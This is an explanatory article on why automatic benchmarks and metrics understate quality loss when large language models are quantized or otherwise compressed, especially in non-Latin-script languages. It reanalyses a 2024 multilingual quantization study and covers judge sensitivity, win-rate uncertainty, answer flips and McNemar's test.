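# Why automatic metrics understate model degradation in non-Latin-script languages

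## What does it mean for a metric to understate degradation?

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) compared a large language model with a compressed copy of itself. The copy's Japanese scores on automatic tests were 1.7% lower on average, but native speakers who read both models' answers to realistic Japanese prompts reported a drop of 16.0%.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training, developers often alter the model to make it cheaper to run or to suit a new purpose. Degradation is any resulting loss in the quality or safety of its outputs compared with the unaltered model. An automatic metric is a score computed without a human reading the outputs. Developers rely on these scores when deciding whether to release an altered model because they are cheap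 and repeatable. A metric understates degradation when it indicates a smaller loss than actually occurred, which leaves the people who receive the worse answers without a score that shows the full loss.

### How compression alters a model

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The main benefit is less memory traffic. As Jokar explains in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), the hardware has to read the weights again for each new token, so storing them in fewer bytes makes output faster and cheaper.

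The simplest method divides each weight w by a scale Δ, rounds the result to the nearest whole number q, and stores q. To use the weight, the computer multiplies back. With N bits per weight:

Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1),  q = round(w / Δ),  recovered weight = q × Δ

At 4 bits, q runs from −7 to 7. For the weights 0.12, −0.33, 0.26 and 0.70, the largest sets the scale at 0.10. The stored integers are 1, −3, 3 and 7, and the recovered weights are 0.10, −0.30, 0.30 and 0.70, so no error exceeds 0.04. If the last weight is 2.80 instead, the scale becomes 0.40, the integers become 0, −1, 1 and 7, and the recovered weights are 0, −0.40, 0.40 and 2.80. The one large value has reduced 0.12 to zero and shifted the next two weights by up to 0.14. Jokar identifies such outliers as the main obstacle at 4 bits. Engineers limit the damage by giving each small group of weights, commonly 128, its own scale.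 Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ also use calibration data (sample texts) to help determine which rounding errors matter most.

Quantizing a model after training has become the default way to make deployment cheaper, and some developers now build the rounding into training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the weights of a model's experts (sub-networks that take up much of its memory) to 4 bits late in training, so that the model can adapt to the lost precision.

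Quantization, pruning, distillation and fine-tuning can all degrade a model. Pruning removes weights, and distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger one. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, and can weaken abilities that the new data do not exercise. All of these changes pose the same measurement problem, because someone has to compare two versions of a model and identify what was lost.

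### What each kind of measurement records

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, record only which option a model picks. A model can start to write stilted Japanese and still pick the same options. When its answers do change, new errors and new correct answers can cancel out in the total score. In mathematics tests with an exact answer, the model usually has to write out several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the final number wrong, but these tests don't grade the wording of the steps.

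Some understatement comes from running the wrong automatic test. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) used GPTQ to reduce the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to 4 bits. The model's accuracy on English MMLU barely changed, going from 61.38% to 61.36%. But it fell from 30.2% to 19.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and from 56.0% to 49.3% on a multilingual version of MMLU, averaged over 14 languages. A developer who had run only English MMLU would have concluded that the compression did no harm, though two other automatic tests showed a loss. Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese model compressed the same way, lost much less on the multilingual test (60.5% to 59.2%), so the size of the hidden loss varies considerably between models.

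Text-similarity metrics compare a model's translation or summary with a reference text. BLEU counts the word sequences that the two share, chrF does much the same with character sequences, and COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) notes that BLEU favours surface resemblance and may miss whether the meaning came through. *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, by Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), used human ratings of 6,530 pairs of translation systems to study how large a score difference must be before people would agree with it. A gap of half a BLEU point matched the human ranking about 55% of the time. A chrF gap of 3.05 points was needed for 90% agreement, and no BLEU gap reached that level. A chrF gap did not mean the same thing in language pairs with Chinese, Japanese or Korean as in other pairs.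 BLEU was much more reliable for successive versions of one system than for unrelated systems, which is mildly encouraging for anyone comparing a model with its own compressed copy.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives each token, and lower is better. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) warns that perplexity mixes up how predictable a language is with how the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, divides it. This problem mostly disappears when comparing two versions of one model on the same text, because the tokens are identical, but it still affects comparisons of how much perplexity rises in different languages. For example, if compression lowers the log-probability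 of a sentence by 1 in each of two languages, and the tokenizer cuts the sentence into 20 tokens in one language and 40 in the other, perplexity rises by 5.1% in the first and only 2.5% in the second.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to evaluate other models' answers, either by scoring each one separately or by choosing between two. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual research, calls these methods direct scoring and pairwise comparison. A reward model, which developers train to predict human preferences, gives each answer a score, and the answer with the higher score wins. LLM judges and reward models both process the whole text, so in principle they can detect clumsy phrasing or a wrong tone, but whether they do depends on how well they handle the language. Human readers who compare two answers side by side can respond to anything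 they notice, and their preferences have been the usual standard for the other measures.

Researchers report these measurements in two different units. For a test score they usually give the relative change:

relative change = (altered score − original score) / original score × 100%

An accuracy that falls from 60 to 59 has a relative change of −1.7%. For preferences, Marchisio and colleagues give a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which one model's answer is preferred, with 50% meaning no difference. They convert win rates into relative changes with the formula (win rate − 50) / 50, so their −16.0% for Japanese corresponds to a win rate of 42% for the compressed model.

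A win rate measures how often one answer is better, not by how much. If every answer from a compressed model were slightly worse, its win rate would be zero and its "drop" 100%. So dividing 16.0 by 1.7 does not give the factor by which the automatic tests understated the damage. We can call a metric insensitive only if we know how much it changes when true quality falls by a known amount.

### Errors of level and errors of change

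A metric can score a model too high or too low and still measure a change correctly. Suppose a lenient judge gives every Japanese answer half a point too much. The original model and its compressed copy both gain half a point, so subtracting one score from the other removes the bias. Subtraction doesn't correct for low sensitivity, which makes the difference between the scores too small.

The algebra is short, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, set it out for judges that label each answer good or bad. Let x be the true share of bad answers. The judge catches a bad answer with probability s and wrongly flags a good one with probability f. It will then report the share

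y = s·x + f·(1 − x)

If the true share rises by d, the reported share rises by (s − f)d, so the judge shrinks every real difference by the factor s − f. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags answers at random.

In an invented example, a judge flags 60% of bad answers (s = 0.6) and 10% of good ones (f = 0.1), and compression doubles the share of bad answers from 10% to 20%. The share of answers flagged rises from 15% to 20%, half the true increase. With a better judge (s = 0.9, f = 0.05), it rises from 13.5% to 22%, or 8.5 of the true 10 points. If the better judge is used in English and the weaker one in Japanese, the same harm looks considerably smaller in Japanese, and a reader would conclude that compression had harmed English more. A judge can produce this gap without being biased against a language if it is worse at telling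 good answers from bad ones in that language.

A metric can be accurate at one level of performance and still understate a decline from it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If a model is right 75% of the time, this judge reports exactly 75%. If the model's true accuracy falls to 65%, the judge reports 69%, a drop of six points instead of ten. The judge overestimates accuracy below 75% and underestimates it above 75%, which brings every pair of scores closer together.

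The same reasoning applies where no judge is involved. On a four-option test, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer will be right a quarter of those times, so a 10-point fall in the share of questions it can answer lowers its score by only 7.5 points. That loss of sensitivity is modest compared with what happens when the test does not measure the property that has deteriorated. Multiple-choice accuracy, for example, has almost no sensitivity to a decline in fluent writing, and adding questions does not change that. More questions do help where sensitivity is merely low, but detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many.

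The relative change also depends on whether a report counts good answers or bad ones. In the example of the weaker judge, the share of good answers fell from 90% to 80%, a relative drop of 11.1%, but the judge reported a fall from 85% to 80%, a relative drop of 5.9%. The share of bad answers doubled from 10% to 20%, but the judge reported a rise from 15% to 20%, a relative increase of 33%. A small relative drop in good answers can therefore hide a large increase in how often users get bad ones.

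All this assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both versions of the model. Compression may break that assumption by introducing faults that the original seldom showed. Suppose the weaker judge catches only 30% of the compressed model's bad answers because they are subtler. It would then flag 14% of answers as bad when the true figure is 20%. Since it flagged 15% for the original, the compression would look like an improvement. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found unequal error rates in real data. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a Youden's J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A statistical correction that assumed equal error rates could put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. The mismatch may well be smaller for a model and its compressed copy, which are more alike than those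 two unrelated models, but it needs checking in each case.

### Script, resource level and distance from English

A language with a non-Latin script is not necessarily poorly supported, though "non-Latin" easily becomes shorthand for that. Swahili and Yoruba use the Latin script but have comparatively little digital text, while Japanese and Chinese have a great deal. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), about 5% of websites are in Japanese, close to the shares for Spanish (6.0%) and German (5.9%). Website counts can also mislead about a particular model's training data. The public web corpus mC4, which Marchisio and colleagues used as a stand-in for undisclosed training data, holds 164 gigabytes of Japanese and 162 of Italian, but only 39 of Chinese.

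Distance from English is a third property. Vietnamese and Turkish use Latin letters but are unrelated to English, while Russian and Greek use other alphabets but are Indo-European, like English.

Script, resource level and distance from English can each affect a model in a different way. Script affects how text is encoded. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three, which Shani and colleagues connect to longer sequences and less usable training text within a fixed budget. Resource level determines how much a model has had to learn from, and distance affects how much it can reuse of what it learned from English. These effects also interact. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025), a study of Llama 2 and GPT-4, found that training data and language distance each predicted translation quality, and that the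 effect of one depended on the other.

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted one statistical model to scores in 63 languages, using script, language family, resource level and distance from English as predictors. Together these accounted for 79% of the variation between languages on tests of understanding and 92% on tests of reasoning. Average scores rose from 0.42 in the lowest resource tier to 0.70 in the highest. These results describe score levels, and the languages with the lowest scores do not necessarily lose the most when a model is compressed. Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in low-resource languages across the compression methods they tried.

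The languages in the 2024 study make it hard to separate the effect of script from that of distance to English. Its Latin-script languages were German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, all Indo-European. Its other languages were Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, none of which is Indo-European. A difference between the two groups could come from script, distance to English or both. Italian and Japanese have nearly equal amounts of text in mC4, so comparing them roughly controls for the amount of text, but not for distance to English. Isolating script would take additional pairs, such as Russian and Polish, which are both Slavic but use different scripts, with similar amounts of training text for each language.

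## What did the first study of the gap find, and how strong is it?

In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues at Cohere, an AI company, and its research lab published the first broad study of what quantization does to languages other than English. They tested the company's multilingual models: Command R+ with 103 billion weights, Command R with 35 billion, and two versions of Aya 23 with 35 billion and 8 billion. The 16.0% drop in Japanese is one of the 30 results they reported from human evaluation.

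### What the study compared

Marchisio and colleagues compressed the Command models in several ways. W8 stores the weights in 8 bits. W8A8 also rounds the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs, and one variant adds SmoothQuant, which evens out extreme activations. The human results for Japanese come from W4-g, a 4-bit copy of the 103-billion-parameter model made with GPTQ and a separate scale for each group of weights. W4, a cruder 4-bit copy, has one scale for a whole column of weights. The researchers calibrated GPTQ and SmoothQuant on 128 samples of English text. They compressed the Aya models to 8 and 4 bits with a common software library.

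They then ran four kinds of benchmark and averaged most of the scores over five runs:

- mMMLU, a version of MMLU with more than 14,000 questions that Google Translate had put into nine languages.
- MGSM, mathematics word problems that human translators had put into German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, among others.
- FLORES-200, a translation test into and out of English, scored with BLEU.
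- Language Confusion, which checks whether a model answers in the language that the user wants. One half has prompts in that language and the other half has English prompts that ask for an answer in it.

Human raters evaluated only the 103-billion-parameter model, in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. They compared three compressed copies (W8, W8A8 with SmoothQuant, and W4-g) with the original on two sets of 150 prompts. The first set was an internal Cohere suite, written to be harder than public benchmarks and translated from English by people. The second came from Aya Dolly-200, which contains open-ended instructions. Its French and Spanish prompts were machine translations corrected by people, but for the Japanese and Korean prompts, people only removed those that depended on particular cultural or geographic knowledge. Prompt quality on Dolly may therefore differ between the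 Latin-script and non-Latin-script languages.

The raters had native-level command of their language and were fluent in English. For each prompt they read the two answers in shuffled order, scored each from one to five, and recorded a tie, a weak preference or a strong preference. The instructions encouraged them to avoid ties. The published win rates use only the preferences. Marchisio and colleagues also gave the same pairs of answers to GPT-4, as an LLM judge, and to a multilingual reward model, but they report no English results for either.

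### The results for the 4-bit model

The figures below compare W4-g with the uncompressed 103-billion-parameter model. The benchmark rows show relative changes in scores, and the other rows show win rates converted to relative changes.

| | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | −0.3% | −0.5% | −1.7% | −0.6% | −2.0% |
| Benchmark average without mathematics | +0.1% | −0.4% | −0.4% | −0.6% | −0.9% |
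| Internal prompts, GPT-4 judge | −10.5% | −16.6% | −15.3% | −5.8% | – |
| Internal prompts, reward model | −17.0% | +2.0% | 0.0% | −15.6% | – |
| Internal prompts, human raters | −16.6% | −4.6% | −16.0% | −4.6% | −7.4% |
| Dolly prompts, GPT-4 judge | −7.4% | −4.0% | −15.3% | −11.3% | – |
| Dolly prompts, reward model | −2.7% | +4.7% | −15.3% | −5.3% | – |
| Dolly prompts, human raters | −9.4% | −1.4% | +2.6% | −8.0% | −10.0% |

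The benchmark averages do not all cover the same tests. MGSM has no Korean version, so both Korean entries are the same. English has no translation score and no cross-language half of Language Confusion, which leaves it with three tests instead of six.

The study became well known for its Japanese result, a 1.7% loss on automatic metrics against a 16.0% loss in human evaluation. The gap is just as wide in French, at 0.3% against 16.6%. Marchisio and colleagues give both pairs in their introduction, but only the Japanese pair in the abstract. In the human comparisons, the compressed model scored 62.5 out of 150 in French and 63 out of 150 in Japanese. Spanish and Korean had equal and much smaller losses in human evaluation, at 4.6% each.

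### What the 1.7% contains

The Japanese benchmark average fell by 1.7%, which is the mean of six percentage changes. The mathematics score fell the most, by 7.9%, from 63.0% of problems solved to 58.0%. Exam accuracy fell by 2.5%, translation out of Japanese by 0.7%, and the two Language Confusion scores by 1.2% and 0.3%. Translation into Japanese improved by 2.6%.

Mathematics accounts for 1.3 of those 1.7 points. Without it, the Japanese average is −0.4%, the same as for Spanish, and the paper's opening chart shows this smaller number. The pattern was stronger in the 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Averaged over the non-English languages, its mathematics score fell by 13.1%, while its other five scores changed by between −2.0% and +1.0%.

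The benchmarks did show a loss in Japanese, mostly in one test, but averaging diluted it by giving little weight to the tests that 4-bit rounding damaged. Translation and Language Confusion each count twice, so together they make up two thirds of the average. The Japanese Language Confusion prompts were also poor at detecting gradual damage, because the original model already passed 98.6% of them and any answer in Japanese passes, however clumsy.

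### Where the script difference appears

Marchisio and colleagues concluded that quantization does the most harm to languages with non-Latin scripts. The benchmark scores support this, but the human ratings do not. For one of the three compressed copies of the model, raters reported an average loss on the internal prompts of 10.6% for French and Spanish and 10.3% for Japanese and Korean. On Dolly, the losses were 5.4% and 2.7%. French and Spanish did worse in all six combinations of copy and prompt set, with an average loss of 6.4%, compared with 1.7% for Japanese and Korean.

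That difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and French accounts for most of it, so it doesn't show that degradation is worse in Latin-script languages. With two languages in each group, the human data could not detect a moderate difference in either direction. For W4-g on the internal prompts, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups is roughly −16 to +16 points.

The best-known benchmark comparison by script, a loss of 0.7% in Latin-script languages and 1.9% in the others, comes from the cruder W4 copy, which human raters never saw. In GPT-4's judgments of that copy, the loss was larger in French and Spanish (31.6%) than in Japanese and Korean (20.2%), while the reward model's scores showed the opposite pattern (18.7% and 23.8%). For W4-g, the copy that people rated, the benchmark losses without mathematics were 0.4% in Latin-script languages and 0.7% in the others.

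Relative changes also magnify losses in languages where a model starts from a low score. When the researchers compressed the 8-billion-parameter Aya model to 4 bits, its mathematics accuracy fell from 48.0% to 42.4% in English and from 12.8% to 7.2% in Japanese. Both drops are 5.6 points, or 14 fewer correct answers on a 250-problem test, but the relative change is −11.7% in English and −43.8% in Japanese. The paper reports an average mathematics loss of 15.2% for this model in Japanese, Russian and Chinese, against 7.1% in three Latin-script languages. Russian and Chinese alone average a 0.9% loss, because the Chinese score rose.

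Low starting scores do not explain the whole difference. On mMMLU, which is large enough to measure small changes, W4-g lost about 0.8 points of accuracy in the five Latin-script languages and 1.2 points in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Languages with less text in mC4 also tended to lose more. Across nine languages, the amount of text accounted for 24% of the variation in benchmark losses at W8 and 63% at W4, so it may explain some of the apparent effect of script. Italian and Japanese, which have almost equal amounts of text in mC4, both lost 0.4% at W4-g when mathematics was excluded. At W4, Italian lost 1.2% and Japanese 1.4%. In the 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, however, Italian lost 0.1% and Japanese 2.3%.

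Performance did not always drop less in English than in other languages. On the three tests available in English, W4-g lost 2.0% in English and an average of 1.5% in the other languages. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the losses were 1.2% in English and an average of 5.2% in the other languages.

### The GPT-4 judge did not understate the average loss

Marchisio and colleagues' claim that "automatic metrics severely underestimate" the damage fairly describes their benchmarks but not their LLM judge, GPT-4, which is also an automatic metric. On the internal prompts, GPT-4's ratings showed an average loss of 12.1% across the four languages other than English, compared with 10.5% in the human ratings. On Dolly, the losses were 9.5% and 4.1%. The reward model's average losses were 7.7% on the internal prompts and 4.7% on Dolly.

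The comparison between GPT-4 and the raters is especially informative because both evaluated the same answers, and the average gap disappeared. The benchmarks and the human ratings, by contrast, differed in prompts, kind of answer and evaluator. A benchmark of exam questions may miss a loss because counting correct options is a crude way to measure it, or because exam questions don't provoke it. The study's results can't be used to separate these two explanations.

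GPT-4's estimates matched the raters' less closely on individual languages. They were close to the human figures in Japanese and Korean, but GPT-4's estimated loss in Spanish was 16.6%, compared with the raters' 4.6%, and its estimate in French was smaller than theirs. The reward model's scores showed no loss in Japanese on the internal prompts. On Dolly, both automatic judges gave a Japanese loss of 15.3%, while the Japanese raters slightly preferred the compressed model's answers. Each figure comes from at most 150 comparisons, so some of the disagreement is due to chance, and the study provides little evidence about which languages GPT-4 judges well.

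### How precise the human figures are

A win rate of 42% from 150 comparisons has a standard error of

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 150) = 0.040

The 95% interval for the win rate (1.96 standard errors in each direction) is 34.1% to 49.9%. In the study's units, that is a drop of between 0.2% and 31.8%. An exact test of whether 63 out of 150 differs from an even split gives a p-value of about 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

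Ties change this slightly. Some of the published win rates correspond to half a comparison, such as the 62.5 out of 150 in French, so a tie evidently counted as half a win for each model. Half-wins vary less than wins and losses. If p is the win rate and t the share of ties, the variance of one comparison is

p(1 − p) − t/4

If a fifth of the Japanese comparisons had been ties, the interval would run from −30% to −2%. Marchisio and colleagues do not report how many ties there were, but they discouraged ties, so the correction is probably small.

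The Japanese figure is also one of the largest in a table of 30. If compression had made no difference, each result would have about a 5% chance of being at least 16% from zero, so we would expect one or two that large. The table has two, the French and Japanese results for W4-g. After allowing for all 30 results, a single one would need to be about 26% from zero to be convincing.

The 8-bit copy, W8, helps show how large this noise can be. Its benchmark scores were almost the same as the original's, with an average change of −0.2%, so raters should have had little preference between the two. But their results for W8 ranged from −12.0% in Korean to +12.0% in Japanese. The typical size of the ten W8 results (their root mean square) is 6.9%, and tossing a coin for each comparison would have produced about 8.2%. Chance alone can therefore produce swings almost as large as the Japanese drop,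 such as the +12.0% for W8 in Japanese.

Pooling all five languages and both prompt sets gives a firmer result, with 1,500 comparisons for each compressed copy. The overall drop is 1.4% for W8, about 2.5% for W8A8 with SmoothQuant, and 7.5% for W4-g (95% interval 2.5% to 12.6%). The loss grows with the amount of compression, as it should if the raters were noticing real damage. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater than the W4-g interval, because the interval treats the comparisons as independent, while the languages share prompts and each rater presumably judged many answers.

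Pooling the two prompt sets also makes French the language with the best evidence of a loss. W4-g lost 13.0% in French, with an interval from a 24% loss to a 2% loss. It lost 6.7% in Japanese, with an interval from an 18% loss to a 5% gain, and 8.7% in English. Dolly's easier prompts may dilute the loss on the harder ones, but the Japanese results alone are too noisy to establish this, because the difference between −16.0% on one set and +2.6% on the other is about 1.6 standard errors.

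The human ratings therefore reasonably support the claim that people noticed a loss from 4-bit compression. There are too few ratings to establish how large the loss was in any one language, or even that it was larger in French (−16.6%) than in Korean (−4.6%).

### Putting win rates and accuracy on one scale

There is a way to express a benchmark result in the same units as the human ratings. Treat each test question as a contest between the two versions of the model. The compressed model wins if it alone is right, loses if the original alone is right, and otherwise ties. If b is the share of questions it wins and c the share it loses, then

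win rate = b + (1 − b − c) / 2 = 1/2 + (b − c) / 2

The study's formula turns this into (win rate − 1/2) / (1/2) = b − c, which is the change in accuracy in percentage points. On this scale, the Japanese mathematics loss is 5.0% and the exam loss is 1.6% (from 64.4% to 62.8%). A 16.0% drop in human evaluation is equivalent to a 16-point fall in accuracy on a test with right and wrong answers.

This conversion narrows the gap from 1.7 against 16.0 to 5.0 against 16.0, but the two figures still measure different things. On a mathematics test, two correct answers score the same even if one reads much better. A rater asked to avoid ties will choose between them, and if compression makes most answers slightly worse, the rater will usually choose the uncompressed model's answer.

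A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the quality of answers varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation σ, and compression lowers average quality by δ. Let ρ be the correlation between the quality of the two models' answers to the same prompt. If quality follows a normal distribution and raters always choose the better answer,

win rate = Φ(−δ / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two answers are unrelated (ρ = 0), a 42% win rate means that quality fell by 0.29σ. If they are very similar (ρ = 0.9), as one might expect from a model and its compressed copy, the same win rate means a fall of only 0.09σ.

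The raters also scored the answers from one to five, but Marchisio and colleagues published only the preferences. A fall in the average score would have indicated how much worse the answers had become.

### The case for the authors' reading

Marchisio and colleagues argue that difficult, realistic prompts reveal damage that standard benchmarks miss, and several of their results support this. Raters reported an average loss of 5.7% on the harder internal prompts and 2.4% on Dolly, across the three compressed copies and the four languages other than English. Among the benchmarks, scores also fell most on mathematics, which requires the longest chain of correct steps.

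The best evidence comes from automatic evaluation, not human raters. For the cruder W4 copy, the benchmark average fell by 2.5%. On the internal prompts, the loss across four languages was 25.9% when judged by GPT-4 and 21.2% when judged by the reward model, with a substantial drop in every language. Losses that large are well outside the range of chance. The two judges are quite different, yet both rated answers to these hard prompts much worse, while most of the benchmarks moved by only a few percent. The 25.9% and 2.5% figures can't be compared directly because they are in different units, but a developer who looked only at the benchmark average would have had little reason to expect such large losses on the prompts.

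The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only two families of models, both from the same developer. They expected similar results from other models, except those optimized differently or trained with a focus on particular tasks, such as code. They also thought losses would be larger in languages that a model had hardly seen in training, but they did not test this.

### Later work with human raters

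As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the central comparison, in which native speakers of a language other than English choose between a quantized model's answers and the original model's. The closest later attempts each leave out part of that comparison.

In *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts*, Nwogo, Ihianle and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, which uses the Latin script, to rate answers from a small Llama model quantized to 4, 5 and 8 bits. The test had 14 prompts, and 18 people gave valid responses. The researchers report that the 4-bit answers repeated themselves, mixed in standard English and often sounded like direct translations, while the 8-bit answers were the most natural. But BERTScore, an automatic metric that compares an answer's meaning with a reference answer,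 was only 0.9% lower at 4 bits than at 8. Perplexity, also an automatic metric, was best at 4 bits, so its ranking was the reverse of the raters'. These results agree with the 2024 finding, but the sample is very small and the study didn't include an unquantized version for comparison.

Apple has collected human ratings on a larger scale. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model for phones, which Apple compressed to 2 bits per weight, with further training to recover the lost quality. Human raters compared its answers with those of rival models in groups of locales that included Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Because these ratings compare the finished model with its competitors, they cannot isolate the effect of compression.

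Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) addressed the 2024 study directly in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*. They compressed Llama 3.3 70B using calibration text in English, Norwegian or Malayalam, and found no significant differences between the three on English and Norwegian test questions. For the multiple-choice questions, they restricted the model to a single token, so the quality of its Norwegian could not affect the result. They acknowledged that a loss of naturalness is hard to measure without native raters, whom they lacked the resources to hire. They also misreported the 2024 human result as an average drop of 13.1%, which is the 35-billion-parameter model's loss on mathematics. The correct average for W4-g on the internal prompts is 10.5%.

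Two editions of an annual competition in compressing translation models have covered non-Latin scripts with automatic metrics alone. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gaido, Gowda and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 4-bit copy of Aya Expanse 8B scored 44.6 from Japanese to Chinese, against 44.5 for the original, and that both scored 25.4 from English to Arabic. From Czech to German, the copy scored slightly higher than the original (55.7 against 55.3) but produced 103 suspiciously long lines, a possible sign of invented content, compared with 83 from the original. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores of 4-bit copies of Gemma 3 12B differed from the original's by no more than the metrics' noise in Chinese and Egyptian Arabic, and proposes adding human or LLM judges in future editions.

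Gowda (2026), describing an entry to that second competition, found that some metrics showed harm from 4-bit compression and others did not. He used earlier human rankings of translations to decide which metric to trust, and concluded that a small loss remained. Among other studies of quantization outside English, *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) relied on translation metrics, *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) on perplexity and multiple-choice questions, and *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) on benchmarks.

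A repeat of the study would need more prompts than the original. If the true Japanese win rate is 42%, another study with 150 prompts would have only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant loss. Roughly 300 prompts per language would raise that chance to 80%. Detecting a loss half as large (a win rate of 46%) with the same chance would take about 1,200.

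## Why can a benchmark score hold steady while a model's answers change?

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, regardless of which ones. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions before and after compression. The compressed copy gets 80 questions wrong that the original got right, and 70 right that the original got wrong. Its accuracy falls by one percentage point, but 150 answers, or 15%, have changed between right and wrong. Each of these changes is called a flip, and the share of questions that flip is called churn.

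Two versions of a model can get the same score while getting many different questions right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if both versions score 60%, the questions that both get right can make up anywhere from 20% to 60% of the test. This is true in any language, and benchmark averages like those in the 2024 multilingual study report only the net change.

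### Why flips nearly cancel

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced the flips measure in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven tests. Accuracy changed by 0–2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The measure excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, and including them would have raised the MMLU figure by 43%.

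Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance, which is surprising because a wrong answer on a four-option test can also change to either of two other wrong options. They nearly balance because the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding errors shift the probabilities slightly, so they mostly change answers where this gap is small, and those answers are more often wrong to begin with. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

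If the original model is right 60% of the time, those rates mean that compression turns a correct answer wrong on 3.0% of all questions and changes a wrong answer on another 5.3%. A third of the changed wrong answers would become correct by chance, and Dutta and colleagues observed somewhat more. If 40% of them become correct, compression corrects 2.1% of all questions, and accuracy falls by only 0.9 points.

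To test whether written answers suffered, the researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that call for free-form replies, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to 6.80 after 4-bit compression with GPTQ. Some of that drop may be noise, since an 8-bit GPTQ copy with hardly any flips also lost 0.21 points, and one 4-bit copy of the 13B model scored 0.29 points higher than its original. The researchers also read the 70B model's answers themselves and found that a 4-bit copy ignored instructions and made mistakes more often. For example, when a prompt asked for a story that began with a given sentence, the copy began with a different one. They chose their published examples from about 30 questions with similar problems, so the examples show the kind of damage but not how common it was.

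Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same cancellation in public evaluation records, using 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on a single test. The median churn was 12.0%, more than five times the median change in accuracy (2.2 points). In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, yet 128 of these contained flips, and the median churn among the 145 was 7.2%. Newer compression methods changed fewer answers, with a median churn of 13.7% in hobbyists' copies of 2023-era models and 4.8% in a software vendor's later copies. But the change in accuracy shrank by the same factor, so just as large a proportion of the flips cancelled out.

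In the most extreme case of identical scores before and after compression, a 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter model answered 198 questions on one MMLU subject. Compression changed 34 answers (17.17%) from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right, so the score stayed the same although about a third of the answers had changed. This case is far from typical, and exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on such a small test.

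Cancellation can be even stronger between two compressed copies of a model. Singh compressed Qwen 2.5 7B with GPTQ and with AWQ and gave both copies 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.7% of the problems one copy was right and the other wrong. In five of eight such comparisons, using a different sample of calibration text reversed which method scored higher.

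### Testing for a net loss

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether broken answers outnumber repaired ones by more than chance would explain. It ignores every question that both versions got right or both got wrong. If compression caused no net loss, each remaining question was equally likely to flip in either direction, like a coin toss. With b broken answers and c repaired ones, the test statistic is

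(b − c)² / (b + c)

In Singh's extreme cell, b and c are both 34, so the statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1. This is correct, since the flips balance exactly and give no evidence that the model got worse overall. But the result doesn't show that the two models are equivalent, because with 68 flips among 198 questions, the 95% interval for the net change runs from about −8 to +8 points.

A given drop in accuracy is also more convincing when fewer answers flip. In the opening example, 80 broken and 70 repaired answers give a statistic of 0.67 and a p-value of about 0.4, so the one-point loss could easily be chance. If compression had broken 12 answers and repaired 2, accuracy would have fallen by the same one point, but the statistic would be 7.1 and the p-value about 0.01.

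*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test to look only for losses. On about 20,000 questions, the adapted test detected a 0.29-point drop in Llama 3.3 70B that most developers would have dismissed as noise.

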